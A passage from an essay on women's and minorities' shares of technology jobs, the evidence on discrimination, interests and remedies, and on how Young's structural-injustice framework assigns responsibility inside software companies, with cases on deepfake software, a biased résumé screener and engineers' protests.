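These figures are estimates from a sample. The 2025 averages leave out October because of a government shutdown, and the agency changed how it classified some occupations between the two years. Still, the number of women in computer and mathematical jobs grew by about 71% in ten years, and the number of men by 48%. Women's share rose by less than three percentage points because men had started with three-quarters of the jobs. More than a third of that rise comes from one category, "other mathematical science occupations", which includes data scientists. Without it, women's share in 2025 would be 26.4%.

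The label "minorities" is misleading here because racial groups differ widely in their access to software jobs. Asian workers' share of software jobs is five times their share of all jobs, while Black and Hispanic workers' shares are less than half their shares of all jobs. White Americans held 62.2% of computing jobs and 75.7% of all jobs in 2025, which doesn't support the claim in the OECD's *Inclusive outreach strategies for a more diverse tech workforce* that they are "vastly over-represented" in computing. The comparison is rough because the figures also count many Hispanic workers as white.

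Women's share is lower in Europe, though the definitions differ from the American ones. According to Eurostat figures reported in Cyprus Mail's *ICT specialist employment in Cyprus dips, gender gap persists* (2026), women made up 19.5% of the EU's information and communication technology (ICT) specialists in 2025, three percentage points more than in 2015. Few European governments collect data on race, so the nearest substitute is country of birth. According to the OECD, the foreign-born share of ICT professionals in the EU rose from 6% to 12% between 2012 and 2022.

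Neither Europe nor the United States has an official data series for AI roles. The OECD uses an annual survey by Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Over about a decade, women made up between 5% and 8% of the data scientists and machine-learning experts who responded, and in 2022 they made up 4% of those in the United States. But women hold 41.8% of the jobs in the official American category that includes data scientists. That category is broader than AI work, and people choose whether to answer the survey, so the true share of women in AI work probably lies between the two figures.

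### Entry, pay, promotion and departure

A group's share of the workforce reflects decisions made over forty years, so the make-up of younger age groups is a better sign of who is entering now. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Closing in on the ICT gender gap* reports that women's share of IT jobs in Germany rose in almost all age groups between 2015 and 2025, and was highest among people aged 25 to 34.

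The OECD cites census data showing that in 2019 American women earned less than men in 69 of 70 detailed science and technology occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports that across the whole economy, women's median pay for full-time work was 83.4% of men's in the third quarter of 2026. Neither comparison adjusts for experience, hours or employer. Some of the pay difference in technology also comes from men and women doing different jobs, since software developers typically earn about twice as much as support specialists.

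Promotion is the stage with the worst data. Dimitrova (2026), in *Structural barriers to women in ICT as a direct impediment to competitiveness*, found that neither the EU nor any national system records promotions into first-line technical management by gender. The American table allows a comparison between managers and the computing workforce. Managers are older than other computing workers (their median age is 46, against 41), so we should compare them with the workforce of some years ago. Women were 24.7% of computing workers in 2015 and 25.1% of computing managers in 2025, which suggests that promotion does not greatly reduce their share. Black workers were 8.6% of the workforce in 2015 but only 4.5% of the managers in 2025, a gap that the time lag can't explain. The comparison is crude, because people also become managers from outside computing, but it suggests that racial disparities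 in promotion deserve at least as much attention as gender disparities get.

Two studies give different explanations for why women leave science and engineering. Cech and Blair-Loy (2019), in *The Changing Career Trajectories of New Parents in STEM*, followed American scientists and engineers after their first child and found that 43% of new mothers left full-time work in the field, compared with 23% of new fathers. Hunt (2016), in *Why Do Women Leave Science and Engineering?*, compared departures across fields and found that women's excess departures relative to men came from engineering, mainly among women dissatisfied with pay and promotion, and that family was a secondary factor. Both can be right, because mothers leave many kinds of work and Hunt asked why women leave science and engineering in particular.

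### Young on merit and the division of labour

In her 1990 book, Young separates the question of who gets existing jobs from the question of who decides what those jobs consist of, how much standing they carry and who gives orders to whom. The workforce table covers only the first question. It can show that women hold 20% of software jobs, but not why the person who writes a program has more standing than the person who helps customers use it.

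In the book, Young also argues against the idea that merit justifies how societies distribute good jobs. She doesn't object to choosing competent people, but she argues that ranking applicants by merit would be fair only if employers could measure their work without relying on values or culture, and that most jobs have no such measures. Drawing on the German sociologist Claus Offe, she gives several reasons. Most jobs involve too many different tasks to combine into one score. People work together, so it is hard to tell who contributed what. Many jobs leave a lot to the worker's discretion. And the managers who judge the work often don't know how to do it, so they judge whether someone seems reliable, confident or cooperative instead. Young concludes that choosing criteria is a political act, and that the people it affects should take part in it.

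Young's claim is weakest for coding tests, because a program passes its tests or fails them and an employer can give ten applicants the same problem. It is strongest for promotion, where a company also wants code that other people can understand, good judgement about what to build, and help for colleagues, which are much harder to score. Dimitrova says that when criteria such as "leadership potential" are vague, assessors tend to credit men's results to ability and women's to circumstances or the team. The best evidence comes from outside technology. Benson, Li and Shue found in *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* that women at a large American retail chain got higher ratings than men for performance but lower ones for potential. The potential ratings explained 30% to 50% of the gap in promotions, and women went on to outperform men with the same potential rating.

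Young's third tool is the distinction between professionals and people who carry out others' plans, which underlies her idea of powerlessness. She objects to the hierarchy itself, whoever is at the top. She defends affirmative action but thinks it does little about this division because it only changes who gets the scarce good positions.

Young never applied any of this to software companies. Her distinction between planning work and carrying it out is hard to apply there because job titles are a poor guide. A systems analyst may plan other people's work or fill in forms, and a well-paid developer may spend the day on tasks from a list that someone else wrote. The OECD reports that women in ICT often work as project managers instead of developers, and describes this as the less well-paid path. Yet a project manager organises other people's tasks, so the job with more planning can pay less.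 Young's distinction fits the gap between a developer and a data worker much better.

### Discrimination by individuals

The simplest explanation for the figures is that recruiters prefer men and white people. Experiments that change only a candidate's name, like those on language models, can test this. In *Science Faculty's Subtle Gender Biases Favor Male Students* (2012), Moss-Racusin and colleagues asked 127 American science professors to assess a student who wanted to manage a laboratory. The professors rated the student as more competent when the name was John rather than Jennifer, and offered a higher average salary ($30,238 compared with $26,508).

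Williams and Ceci (2015) got the opposite result in *National Hiring Experiments Reveal 2:1 Faculty Preference for Women on STEM Tenure Track*. They asked 873 professors to choose between equally strong candidates for an assistant professorship, and the professors preferred women by about two to one. The results may differ because John and Jennifer had mixed records, which leave room for stereotypes to influence the professors' judgment, while Williams and Ceci described outstanding candidates. In both studies, the professors knew they were taking part in research and had no real job to fill.

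Field experiments with real employers avoid that problem. Schaerer and colleagues (2023) combined 85 of them in *On the Trajectory of Discrimination*, covering more than 360,000 applications sent between 1976 and 2020. Employers used to favour men for jobs that men typically hold, but this preference shrank and had disappeared or slightly reversed by the last decade of the data. Discrimination against men who applied for typically female jobs continued. In a similar analysis of American experiments since 1989, Quillian and colleagues (2017) found no sign of a decline in racial discrimination against Black applicants, with white applicants getting 36% more callbacks than equally qualified Black applicants. Most of these experiments concerned jobs outside technology.

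Software projects also keep records of how people judge one another's work. On GitHub, where programmers share code, anyone can propose a change to a project. *Gender Differences and Bias in Open Source* (Terrell and colleagues, 2017) found that project owners accepted 79% of women's proposals and 75% of men's. But among people new to a project, women's acceptance rate was 71.8% when their profile hid their gender and 62.5% when it showed it. Men's rate also fell, but by less. The researchers did not assign profiles at random, so women who show their gender may differ in other ways from those who don't. *The Role of Social Identity in Shaping Biases Against Minorities* (Sultana, Cavaletto and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found a similar gap between developers perceived as white and other developers.

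Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2022) examined how often reviewers at Google pushed back on a colleague's code more than the change seemed to warrant. The odds of such pushback were 21% higher for women than for men. Compared with white developers, the odds were 54% higher for Black developers and 42% higher for Asian developers, who are well represented in the industry. The odds were highest for people over 60.

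The company interviewing.io ran an experiment in 2016, disguising applicants' voices in 234 practice interviews. Women did no better when they sounded like men. The company also noticed that women were about seven times as likely as men to give up on the site after one or two poor interviews. The sample was small, but the findings suggest that a gap in results may come from differences in who keeps trying.

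This evidence makes it unlikely that recruiters rejecting women's résumés is now the main reason for women's low share of technology jobs. It does less to rule out bias after people are hired, or racial discrimination in hiring.

### Interests and schooling

Women may simply want these jobs less. Among 15-year-olds in OECD countries, 8% of boys but only 1% of girls say they want to work in ICT. The OECD adds that this gap has widened even though boys and girls do about equally well in mathematics and science. *Men and Things, Women and People* (Su, Rounds and Armstrong, 2009) combined surveys of about half a million people and found that men are more interested in working with things and women in working with people. The difference was 0.93 standard deviations, which is large for psychology.

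By a rough calculation, the difference in interests could account for women's share of developers' jobs. It assumes that interest in things follows a bell curve for each sex, that men's average is 0.93 standard deviations higher, and that people become developers only if their interest is above a level that 30% of men reach. About 7% of women would then reach it, and women would be 20% of developers, almost exactly their actual share. But the result depends heavily on the chosen level. If only 10% of men reach it, women's share falls to 12%. The model also doesn't explain why women hold 44% of systems analysts' jobs.

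Interests also change faster than innate traits could. Women's share of American computer science degrees fell from about 37% in the mid-1980s to about 18% around 2010, so something other than their nature must have influenced their choices. Neither figure shows what women would choose in a just society.

Part of the gender gap in technology jobs arises in school. The OECD reports that 18% of young men in the EU can write code, compared with 9% of young women. However, many people, including many women, enter these jobs without a computing degree. Eurostat's *Men remain the majority of ICT-educated employed people* (2026) counts 3.4 million workers with an ICT education, while Dimitrova puts the number of ICT specialists at 10.5 million, so at least two-thirds of the specialists must have studied something else. Women are 19.5% of the specialists but 16.6% of the workers with an ICT education.

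Schooling accounts for more of the gap for Black Americans. According to the OECD, they earned 7% of science and technology bachelor's degrees in 2018, which is close to their 5.4% share of software jobs. Hispanic Americans earned 12% of the degrees and hold 6.1% of the jobs. Hispanic graduates are younger on average, so their share of jobs may partly lag behind their share of degrees, but degrees alone don't explain the difference.

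### Networks, hours and workplace culture

People often hear of a job through someone they know. In *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, Beaman, Keleher and Magruder (2018) tested how this affects women by running an experiment during a real recruitment drive in Malawi. Men recommended few women, although they could name qualified ones when the employer asked for women. The setting was very different from a technology firm, but a software team that is 80% male and fills its vacancies through friends would have the same problem.

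Advertising can have a similar effect. Lambrecht and Tucker placed an advertisement for science and technology careers on Facebook in 191 countries, and fewer women than men saw it. They traced this largely to price. Other advertisers pay more to reach young women, so a system that buys the cheapest views will show the advertisement mostly to men. This is close to Young's model of injustice, because a shampoo company that bids for women's attention contributes to the outcome without intending to keep women out of technology jobs.

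The claim that long hours hold women back fits Young's account of unpaid care, but the evidence for it in technology is mixed. In *A Grand Gender Convergence* (2014), the economist Claudia Goldin argued that women lose most in jobs that pay disproportionately for long and unpredictable hours, such as corporate law. She found that technology jobs do this less than business jobs and have smaller pay gaps. Dimitrova cites an EU survey in which 34% of women and 30% of men with children under twelve found it hard to combine work and childcare at least four days a week. That four-point gap is too small to explain much. Dimitrova suggests that this pressure comes just when people would get their first promotion, but says that nobody has shown this.

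There is plenty of testimony about workplace culture. In *Mind the gap*, Guzmán, Fischer and Kok (2023) surveyed 359 people in technical software jobs, half of them women. Women reported small slights more often than men, such as colleagues avoiding eye contact or handing them menial tasks, and felt they had less authority to make necessary decisions. They did not report significantly more interruptions in meetings, perhaps the best-known complaint of this kind.

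Sultana and colleagues gave 253 software workers short scenarios about biased treatment and asked whether the same had happened to them. Women were more than three times as likely as men to report bias in career development and in the tasks they were given, and people from marginalised ethnic groups reported more attacks on their identity. Unusually, the researchers also asked whether respondents had ever acted like the person at fault in the scenarios. Those who said yes often cited workplace culture and stereotypes about women as reasons.

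Both surveys recruited partly through groups for women or minorities, where people with bad experiences may be more likely to answer. Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge earlier studies that found little difference. In one, men and women in technical jobs had very similar views of their teams and of the recognition they received. In another, most women core developers of open-source projects had experienced no gender discrimination there. People who had already left could not take part, so such studies may also miss the worst cases.

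### How small differences compound

None of these causes seems large enough to explain the figures by itself, but it doesn't have to be. Suppose that 30% of the people who might enter a technology career are women. To reach a senior post, they have to get through five stages: choosing the subject, finishing a course, getting hired, staying for ten years and winning promotion. At each stage, women's pass rate is 0.9 times men's. After five stages, the ratio of women to men has shrunk by a factor of

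0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

There were 30 women for every 70 men at the start, and there are now 17.7, so women's share has fallen from 30% to about 20% (17.7/87.7).

A ratio of 0.9 is easy to miss. If half of the men and 45% of the women pass a stage, a manager who handles twenty applications will never notice the difference, and a regulator who uses the American four-fifths test will find nothing wrong, because 0.9 is above 0.8. The combined ratio of 0.59 would fail that test badly, but no single organisation produced it. Making pass rates equal at one stage, with nothing else changed, would raise the final share of women only to 22%.

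The example assumes that the stages don't affect one another, which is doubtful. If women face a harder test at an early stage, those who pass may be better than the men who pass, and so do better later. That could be one reason project owners on GitHub accepted more of women's proposals overall. An early disadvantage could also make later stages harder, since someone who gets dull tasks in her second year will have less to show when she applies for promotion in her fifth. The arithmetic shows only that small gaps could produce the disparity.

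### When people choose different work

If women choose other work because they prefer it, it's not obvious that anyone has a complaint. A woman who could have been a programmer but became a doctor has a good income, a respected job and plenty of room to use her abilities. An unequal share of software jobs isn't by itself the systematic threat that Young's definition of structural injustice requires.

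Young would say that choice doesn't settle the matter either, because people choose among the options that their positions give them. But this is true of every choice, including the choices of the men who become programmers. To call the disparity unjust, she needs to show more than social influence, namely that:

- women or minorities face obstacles that others in similar circumstances don't;
- these obstacles come from the normal working of schools, firms and families;
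- the people who meet them end up with less control over their working lives or less chance to use their abilities, and not just with a different job;
- other arrangements would remove the obstacles at a reasonable cost.

This list extends Young's definition, which she never applied to such a case. Under it, the future doctor has little claim to be suffering structural injustice. A mother who wanted to stay in software but left because no employer would take her part-time has a much stronger claim, as does a support specialist whose manager never considers her for any other role. Black Americans have a stronger claim still, because there is direct evidence of discrimination in hiring and because poorer schools also narrow their other options.

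One could argue that the disparity matters even if every choice was free, because those who build technology have power over those who use it. Young's idea of domination supports this argument, but the remedy it implies is to give users a share in decisions about the products, which hiring more women as programmers would not do. Wajcman and Erin Young (2023) similarly argue in *Feminism confronts AI* that adding women and people from marginalised groups is not enough without an upheaval in the culture and politics of technology companies.

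### The retreat from diversity programmes

Many American technology companies set targets for hiring or promoting women and minorities after the protests of 2020, but began to withdraw them in early 2025. In January, Meta ended its targets and its rule that managers must consider a diverse set of candidates, citing a changing legal and political landscape. Google dropped its hiring targets in February. President Trump had by then revoked a 1965 order that required federal contractors to practise affirmative action, and told contractors to certify that they ran no unlawful diversity programmes. Apple's shareholders, however, voted by a large majority to keep the company's policies.

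Dimitrova reports that the European Commission, by contrast, adopted a new gender equality strategy in March 2026 and, with several national development agencies, launched a €15 million programme for women's leadership in public-sector ICT.

Supporters of diversity programmes often defended them as good for profits. Dimitrova still does, citing McKinsey's finding that companies with the most gender-diverse leadership are 39% more likely to outperform those with the least. This is a weak basis for defending the programmes, because profitable companies may find it easier to recruit diverse leaders, and Green and Hand (2024) could not reproduce McKinsey's pattern among large American companies. Young's case for them doesn't depend on profits. She argued that they counteract the biases of those who judge merit, and she accepted that they treat people differently by group.

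Nobody yet knows how the retreat has affected the workforce. Women held about 27% of American computing jobs in 2022 and 27.5% in 2025, so their share was hardly changing while the programmes were running. The effect will be harder to measure because Google, Meta and Microsoft stopped publishing their annual workforce figures in 2025.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

Hiring of junior developers has fallen at the same time. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from the largest American payroll company to show that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers kept growing. The paper finds a similar pattern in other occupations where AI can do much of the work, even when comparing workers within the same firm.

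AI is a plausible cause of the fall in junior hiring, because companies used to give beginners the small, well-defined tasks that AI now does well. But interest rates rose sharply in 2022, companies had overhired during the pandemic, and advertisements for software jobs were already falling before ChatGPT appeared that November. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found almost no effect of AI chatbots on the pay or hours of 25,000 workers in exposed occupations. Their data end in 2024, before AI agents could take over whole programming tasks. AI has probably contributed to the fall, but how much is uncertain.

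This harms young people directly. In 2025 only 6% of American software developers were under 25, compared with 12% of all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It may harm women more than men, since women's share of technology jobs is highest among younger workers in countries such as Germany. Eurostat reports that the number of employed women with an ICT education fell by 2.6% between 2024 and 2025, while the total for both sexes rose by 5.1%, so the number of men rose by about 7%. A single year's change in a survey may be noise, and Eurostat doesn't connect it with AI.

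Even if the fall in hiring affects everyone equally, it slows change. Imagine a company whose engineers are 20% women and whose new recruits are 30% women. If it replaces a tenth of its engineers each year, women's share reaches 24% after five years. If it replaces only a twentieth, the share reaches 22%.

This is also an example of what Young, following Sartre, called counter-finality. A company that stops training beginners saves money and can still hire experienced people whom other companies have trained. If most companies do the same, there will be fewer experienced people to hire, unless AI can do their work too.

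### Remedies with measured effects

Diversity training is the most popular remedy and among the least effective. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 American workplaces over three decades and found that training did little to bring women and Black people into management. Mentoring had modest effects, and the best results came from making someone responsible, such as a committee or a manager who had to report on progress. The companies that did this may have been the ones already serious about change, so the effect could be smaller than it looks.

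Hiding names to prevent discrimination can backfire. In an experiment reported by Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), France's employment service removed names from résumés, and the employers who had volunteered to take part became less likely to interview minority candidates. These employers had apparently been making allowances for gaps in minority candidates' records, which they could no longer put in context without names.

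Measures that bring in more applicants have a better record:

- In a large French experiment cited by the OECD, an hour with a female scientist raised the probability that girls in their last year of school would enter selective science and technology programmes by 20% to 30%.
- Del Carpio and Guadalupe (2022), in *More Women in Tech?*, found that a message about successful women in technology raised applications to a coding course for women in Peru from 7% to 15% of those who saw it.
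- Dimitrova cites a study with more than 37,000 participants in which neutral synonyms for stereotypically masculine words in job advertisements led more women to apply. The study didn't cover senior posts.

In the five-stage example, starting with a fifth more women would raise their final share from 20% to 23%, slightly more than completely fixing one later stage would.

The largest change on record came from several reforms made together. Carnegie Mellon University raised women's share of new computer science students from 7% in 1995 to 42% in 2000. It gave less weight to programming experience in admissions, added introductory courses for students without it, and worked with school teachers. There was no control group, so it is unclear which step mattered most. The university had found that many students who arrived with less experience caught up, which meant that under its old admissions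 rule it had been rejecting people who could do the work.

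## Responsibility inside technology companies

A programmer at a technology company usually works on one small part of a product. If the product harms someone, she and her colleagues can often each say truthfully that they did what their manager asked and that the problem came from another part. The tenants and shoppers in Young's examples are in a similar position, but the programmer also has a contract, a boss and a team. These give her more to lose than a shopper has, and more ways to influence the result.

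### Why blame fits software work badly

Lin and Chen explain why it is hard to show that people who develop AI had the control and knowledge that the liability model requires. So many people work on an AI system that often nobody has enough control over its effects, a situation philosophers call the problem of many hands. A résumé screener might combine one company's language model, a free program for reading PDF files and a customer's hiring records. Even the engineers who assembled it may not be able to explain why it gave a particular applicant a low score.

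The way teams divide work also narrows what each person thinks about. A programmer typically picks up a ticket, a short description of one task, and finishes when the software does what the ticket describes. Robinson, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Infrastructural justice for responsible software engineering*, call the resulting attitude "task responsibility". They retell the case of an engineer who wrote a program to move an X-ray device to various heights above a table. The program worked as specified, but nobody had asked the engineer for a safety check. When a technician set the device to table-top height while a patient was on the table, it crushed the patient.

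Most mass-market software also comes with a licence that sets out the producer's rights and disclaims the producer's accountability for harm, so the user often gets the blame. Robinson and colleagues add that fear of liability makes developers defensive, whereas aviation and medicine have become safer partly by studying their mistakes.

People and companies can still be at fault. Whoever approved the X-ray program without asking where the patient would be may well deserve blame, and a company chooses to put a disclaimer in its licence. But looking for culprits will miss a good deal, because many developers do not think such questions are theirs to answer. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated accountabilities in the “AI supply chain”*, found this attitude in interviews with 27 AI engineers, who build systems out of modules that other people wrote. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions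 of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, who tended to see themselves as carrying out requirements set by more powerful bodies.

### Infrastructural responsibility

Robinson and colleagues respond by combining Young's social connection model with the work of Susan Leigh Star, a sociologist who studied infrastructure. For Star, infrastructure is a relation between people and things. Most people communicate over the internet without noticing it, but it is an obstacle for a blind person who has no voice or braille system. People usually notice infrastructure only when it breaks down.

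Star's most useful term here is "installed base", the existing code, data, equipment and habits on which new work builds. For example, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients overdoses between 1985 and 1987, reused software from earlier models. Safety mechanisms in the hardware of those models had kept software errors from doing harm, so nobody had found the errors. The makers trusted the software and left the mechanisms out of the Therac-25.

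Robinson and colleagues define "infrastructural injustice" by taking a sentence from Young's 2011 book and replacing the word "structural", so the concept is very close to hers. Their contribution is mainly practical. They tell engineers to look for the structure in how newcomers learn, in conventions, in technical standards and in the installed base, which resembles what Young, following Sartre, called the practico-inert. They also extend responsibility to everyone involved in software, including its users and the people it harms.

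### The deepfake communities

Robinson and colleagues' main case is deepfake software, which uses AI to put one person's face on another person's body in a video. Much of it is open source, so anyone may read, copy and change the code. They cite a 2019 estimate that 96% of deepfakes were pornography that used someone's image without consent.

Many of the software's developers had no such aim. Newcomers often wanted to learn how to "do" AI, and experienced programmers taught them through forums and video tutorials. The newcomers also learned the community's habits. Members usually called the people in the videos "faces" or "data", rarely discussed the effects on them, and valued pornographic examples for the technical knowledge that came with them.

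Project leaders often said that they opposed misuse but could not prevent it, because open-source licences let people use the code for any purpose. Robinson and colleagues reply that somebody chose the licence. Once many programmers have contributed under a common licence such as the General Public Licence, changing it would require the consent of every contributor, and some are impossible to trace. But a project's founder can choose a different licence at the start, such as the Hippocratic licence, which forbids uses that violate human rights laws.

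A founder's choice of licence is an example of a small decision with lasting effects, but a stricter licence probably wouldn't have stopped much abuse. Someone who anonymously makes a pornographic video of a colleague is unlikely to obey a licence, and few volunteers can afford to sue. When Reddit banned such material, much of the community moved elsewhere and shared copies that members had saved. A stricter licence would have more effect on companies, which are identifiable and have lawyers.

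The analysis has two other weaknesses. Robinson and colleagues include LAION-400M, a huge collection of images from the internet, in the installed base of deepfakes, but it appeared in 2021, four years after the first pornographic deepfakes, so it can only have helped later systems. They also list influencers, platform owners, shareholders, journalists, celebrities and the general public among those with some part to play, without saying who should act first. The man who makes the video of his colleague is plainly a culprit, and the structural account explains why it was so easy for him and what the programmers who never met him could have done about it.

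### A résumé screener

Young's four parameters are easier to apply to one product and a few positions. A hypothetical company sells 300 employers software that ranks job applications. It trained its model to recognise applications that resemble those of people employers had hired. Employers had rarely hired people with career breaks, so the model gives them low scores, although nobody intended this.

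An engineer notices the problem and runs a test. She takes 1,000 résumés and makes a copy of each, adding an 18-month break but keeping the total experience the same. The software recommends 500 of the originals and only 380 of the copies. Young never discussed such a case, but her parameters would apply roughly like this:

| | Power | Privilege | Interest | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
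| Engineer | Can test the product but not decide what to sell | High salary and skills that other companies want | Little direct gain from a change | Colleagues, professional societies, perhaps a union |
| Product manager | Sets the team's priorities | High salary, perhaps a bonus for sales | Wants to launch on time | Contacts among engineers, sales staff and customers |
| Chief executive | Can change or withdraw the product | Gains most from sales | Loses money from a delay but wants to avoid a scandal | Trade associations and other vendors |
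| Employer | Can change its requirements or stop using the product | Saves recruiters' time | Misses good applicants, usually without knowing it | Other customers |
| Rejected applicant | Almost none alone | None from this product | Stands to gain most | Other applicants, parents' groups and unions |

The engineer can report the result in writing and suggest a remedy. Deleting the dates from résumés might not be enough, because the model could infer a break from the year someone graduated and the length of each job. She could propose training the model on how well people performed after being hired, including people who had returned from a break. She could also show the test to other engineers first, so that six people raise it with the manager instead of one.

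The product manager writes or approves the tickets, and can make the engineer's test a condition for release. For example, she could require that no new version go on sale if adding a break to the résumés changes the share recommended by more than two percentage points. That might delay the launch by a month, and she would have to defend the delay to people who care mainly about sales.

The chief executive can pay for the delay, tell customers about the fault and let outsiders test the product. A rival may still sell employers a tool that favours unbroken careers. That constrains her and gives her a reason to work with other vendors on a common standard, but she can still fix her own product. Once she has seen the test, she can foresee the harm and remedy it, so on McKeown's account the injustice is avoidable and she is morally responsible for it.

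An employer can ask for the test results before it buys the software. It can also interview a random sample of the people with career breaks whom the software ranked low, to find out whether they could do the job. A small employer has little influence over the vendor, but ten of the vendor's largest customers could probably get the model changed within weeks. The model learned its pattern from the employers' own hiring, so they need to examine that too.

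The applicant has the strongest interest in change and the least information. She receives a rejection and may not know that software was involved. If twenty employers use the product and all reject her, she may conclude that something is wrong with her. She could ask how the employer made its decision, compare experiences with others and complain through a parents' group or a union. But she can't do much of this until she knows what happened, so whatever responsibility she has depends on the company and the employers telling her.

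The chief executive and the employers owe the most, which is clear even without Young's model. Her model is more useful for answering the excuse that an engineer only built what the ticket described. The engineer is still responsible for acting, even though she is not to blame. Young's parameters do not cover what the engineer should do if her manager reads the report and says no.

### Roles and their limits

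Lin and Chen offer more specific advice, arranged by stage of development and by position. They want companies to involve marginalised groups in choosing which problems to work on. Engineers should look for more representative data, but institutions have to collect it first. After a system goes on sale, lawmakers can require evaluations, business owners can pay for them and developers can carry them out.

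One of their examples shows how much an engineer's choice can matter. Poor and Black patients have more knee pain than other patients, and doctors' standard measures of arthritis leave much of the difference unexplained. Pierson and colleagues trained a system on X-rays from a diverse group of patients to predict the patients' own reports of pain instead of doctors' grades. Its predictions explained considerably more of the difference, which suggests that the standard measures had missed physical causes. A team that builds a résumé screener could similarly stop treating employers' past hiring choices as the right answer.

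The advice works best when everyone in the company wants the same result. For harder cases, Lin and Chen point to the philosopher Robin Zheng's role-ideal model (2018). Zheng sees roles such as employee, parent, teacher and citizen as where individuals meet social structure. People keep a structure going by doing what others expect of someone in their role. But a role leaves some room for interpretation, and people can change the structure by pushing the limits of their roles, guided by their idea of what a good teacher or engineer would do.

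An engineer who follows Zheng would treat the test for career breaks as part of good engineering, even if no ticket mentions it. If enough engineers did so, managers would start to expect it, much as many now expect a second programmer to check code before release. Zheng's approach gives the engineer something to do in her daily work, which Young's talk of joining with others does not. It also fits Marin's argument that people's power to change a structure comes from their positions in it.

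A drawback of Zheng's model is that employers have a large say in what counts as a good employee. A product manager may sincerely believe that a good manager launches on time, and the company will promote her for doing so. The rejected applicant has no role inside the company, so she has no role limits to push. Young's parameters at least direct attention to the applicant's interest and the chief executive's power.

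### What technology workers report

The best evidence about engineers who object comes from Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*. In the summer of 2022 they surveyed 115 people who had ethical concerns about software they were asked to work on, and interviewed 21 of them. Survey respondents had been programming for 17 years on average. Most worked outside the largest technology companies, and 80 of the 115 said they were men. The most common concerns were about military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

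The outcome of a concern depended heavily on how far it called the business into question. When one interviewee found an error in safety calculations for construction cranes, the company investigated at once, because it also wanted the numbers to be right. The same man objected to a feature that rounded the coordinates of houses and would have denied some people flood insurance. He proposed a third answer, "maybe", for houses near a boundary, but the client told him she didn't care, and his manager threatened to dismiss him. Another interviewee, who worked for a payday lender, thought the whole business was wrong and saw no point in raising it.

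Some people succeeded by giving a reason other than their real one. A researcher who worried about software that identifies strangers' faces cited a staff shortage to persuade his managers to build a tool that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. Others did the work badly on purpose, asked for another project or resigned. Resignation sometimes ended a project that depended on one person, but often the company just hired a replacement.

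Money and visas affected who felt able to object. An engineer on an American H-1B visa who loses a job usually has sixty days to find another or leave the country. One interviewee found it easier to act after receiving life insurance money when his father died. The emotional strain could also be severe. The man who objected to the insurance feature was so distressed by such demands that he once vomited in the car park before work.

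Widder and colleagues conclude that engineers need power more than they need help spotting problems. Their study shows that experienced, well-paid engineers can see a problem, propose a reasonable solution and still fail to bring about change. It can't show how common such experiences are, because people with strong feelings were more likely to respond. Only two participants mentioned unions as a way to press such concerns.

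Workers may also disagree about what the problem is. *Tech workers' perspectives on ethical issues in AI development* (Browne, Drage and McInerney, 2024) reports on research at a major AI company in 2020 and 2021. The word "bias" confused many workers, who did not necessarily see a connection between the company's diversity programmes and how it built AI. They worried more about old, unwieldy systems that were hard to monitor and repair. An engineer who finds a fault in the résumé screener, for example, may discover that the code is eight years old and the person who wrote it has left.

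It is also hard to make anyone responsible for maintenance. Workers at a multinational technology company, interviewed in the same two years, said it was difficult to give engineers a reason to do the mundane repairs that AI systems depend on. Teams and products changed often, so the people who launched a system might not be there when it failed. This gap is serious because the test for career breaks is of little use if nobody repeats it after the next update. A company could close some of the gap cheaply by naming a person responsible for each system and by counting repairs when it decides on promotions.

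Companies also give some kinds of evidence more weight than others. For *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 technologists, including researchers, developers, artists and activists. Ethical claims gained some acceptance when backed by scholarly authority, numbers or automated tests, but claims from people's own experience did not. A company would therefore probably take the engineer's figures of 500 and 380 more seriously than a letter from a mother the software had rejected, although the letter might describe a problem nobody had thought to measure.

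In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster reviews this literature and finds four common barriers to responsible work: the belief that technology is neutral, workers' lack of power, the division of systems into modules, and company culture. Ruster argues that technical tools such as bias-testing software don't address much of this. That seems right for culture and power, but the engineer needed a test to make her case.

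### Petitions, walkouts and unions

Engineers who can't persuade a manager alone have sometimes had more success acting together. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage with AI. Robinson and colleagues report that a group with rare skills also refused to build a security feature that the project needed. Google let the contract lapse and adopted principles that ruled out AI weapons. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025.

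The engineers refused to do the work themselves, and the company they persuaded was a private one whose executives were also unelected. The government could still use AI and find other suppliers. These facts weaken the objection some people would make, that engineers had no right to overrule an elected government on defence. The objection would be stronger if a few companies controlled all the technology that a government needed.

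About 20,000 Google employees walked out later in 2018 over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Google stopped requiring private arbitration for employees' harassment claims, and soon for other disputes with employees. Two organisers said managers had retaliated against them, which Google denied, and both left in 2019. Protest became riskier after that. In 2024 Google dismissed about fifty people after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with Israel, and kept the contract.

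Microsoft also dismissed several employees who protested against its work for the Israeli military. In September 2025 it cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit used them to store Palestinians' phone calls. The protests had kept attention on the issue, but the newspaper's evidence was probably the more direct cause.

Unions could make such efforts less dependent on a single news story, and a union contract, unlike a petition, could protect an engineer who refuses a task. But few American software engineers belong to a union. Google employees and contractors founded the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021. It has campaigned for members but has never won the right to negotiate with Google for the whole workforce.

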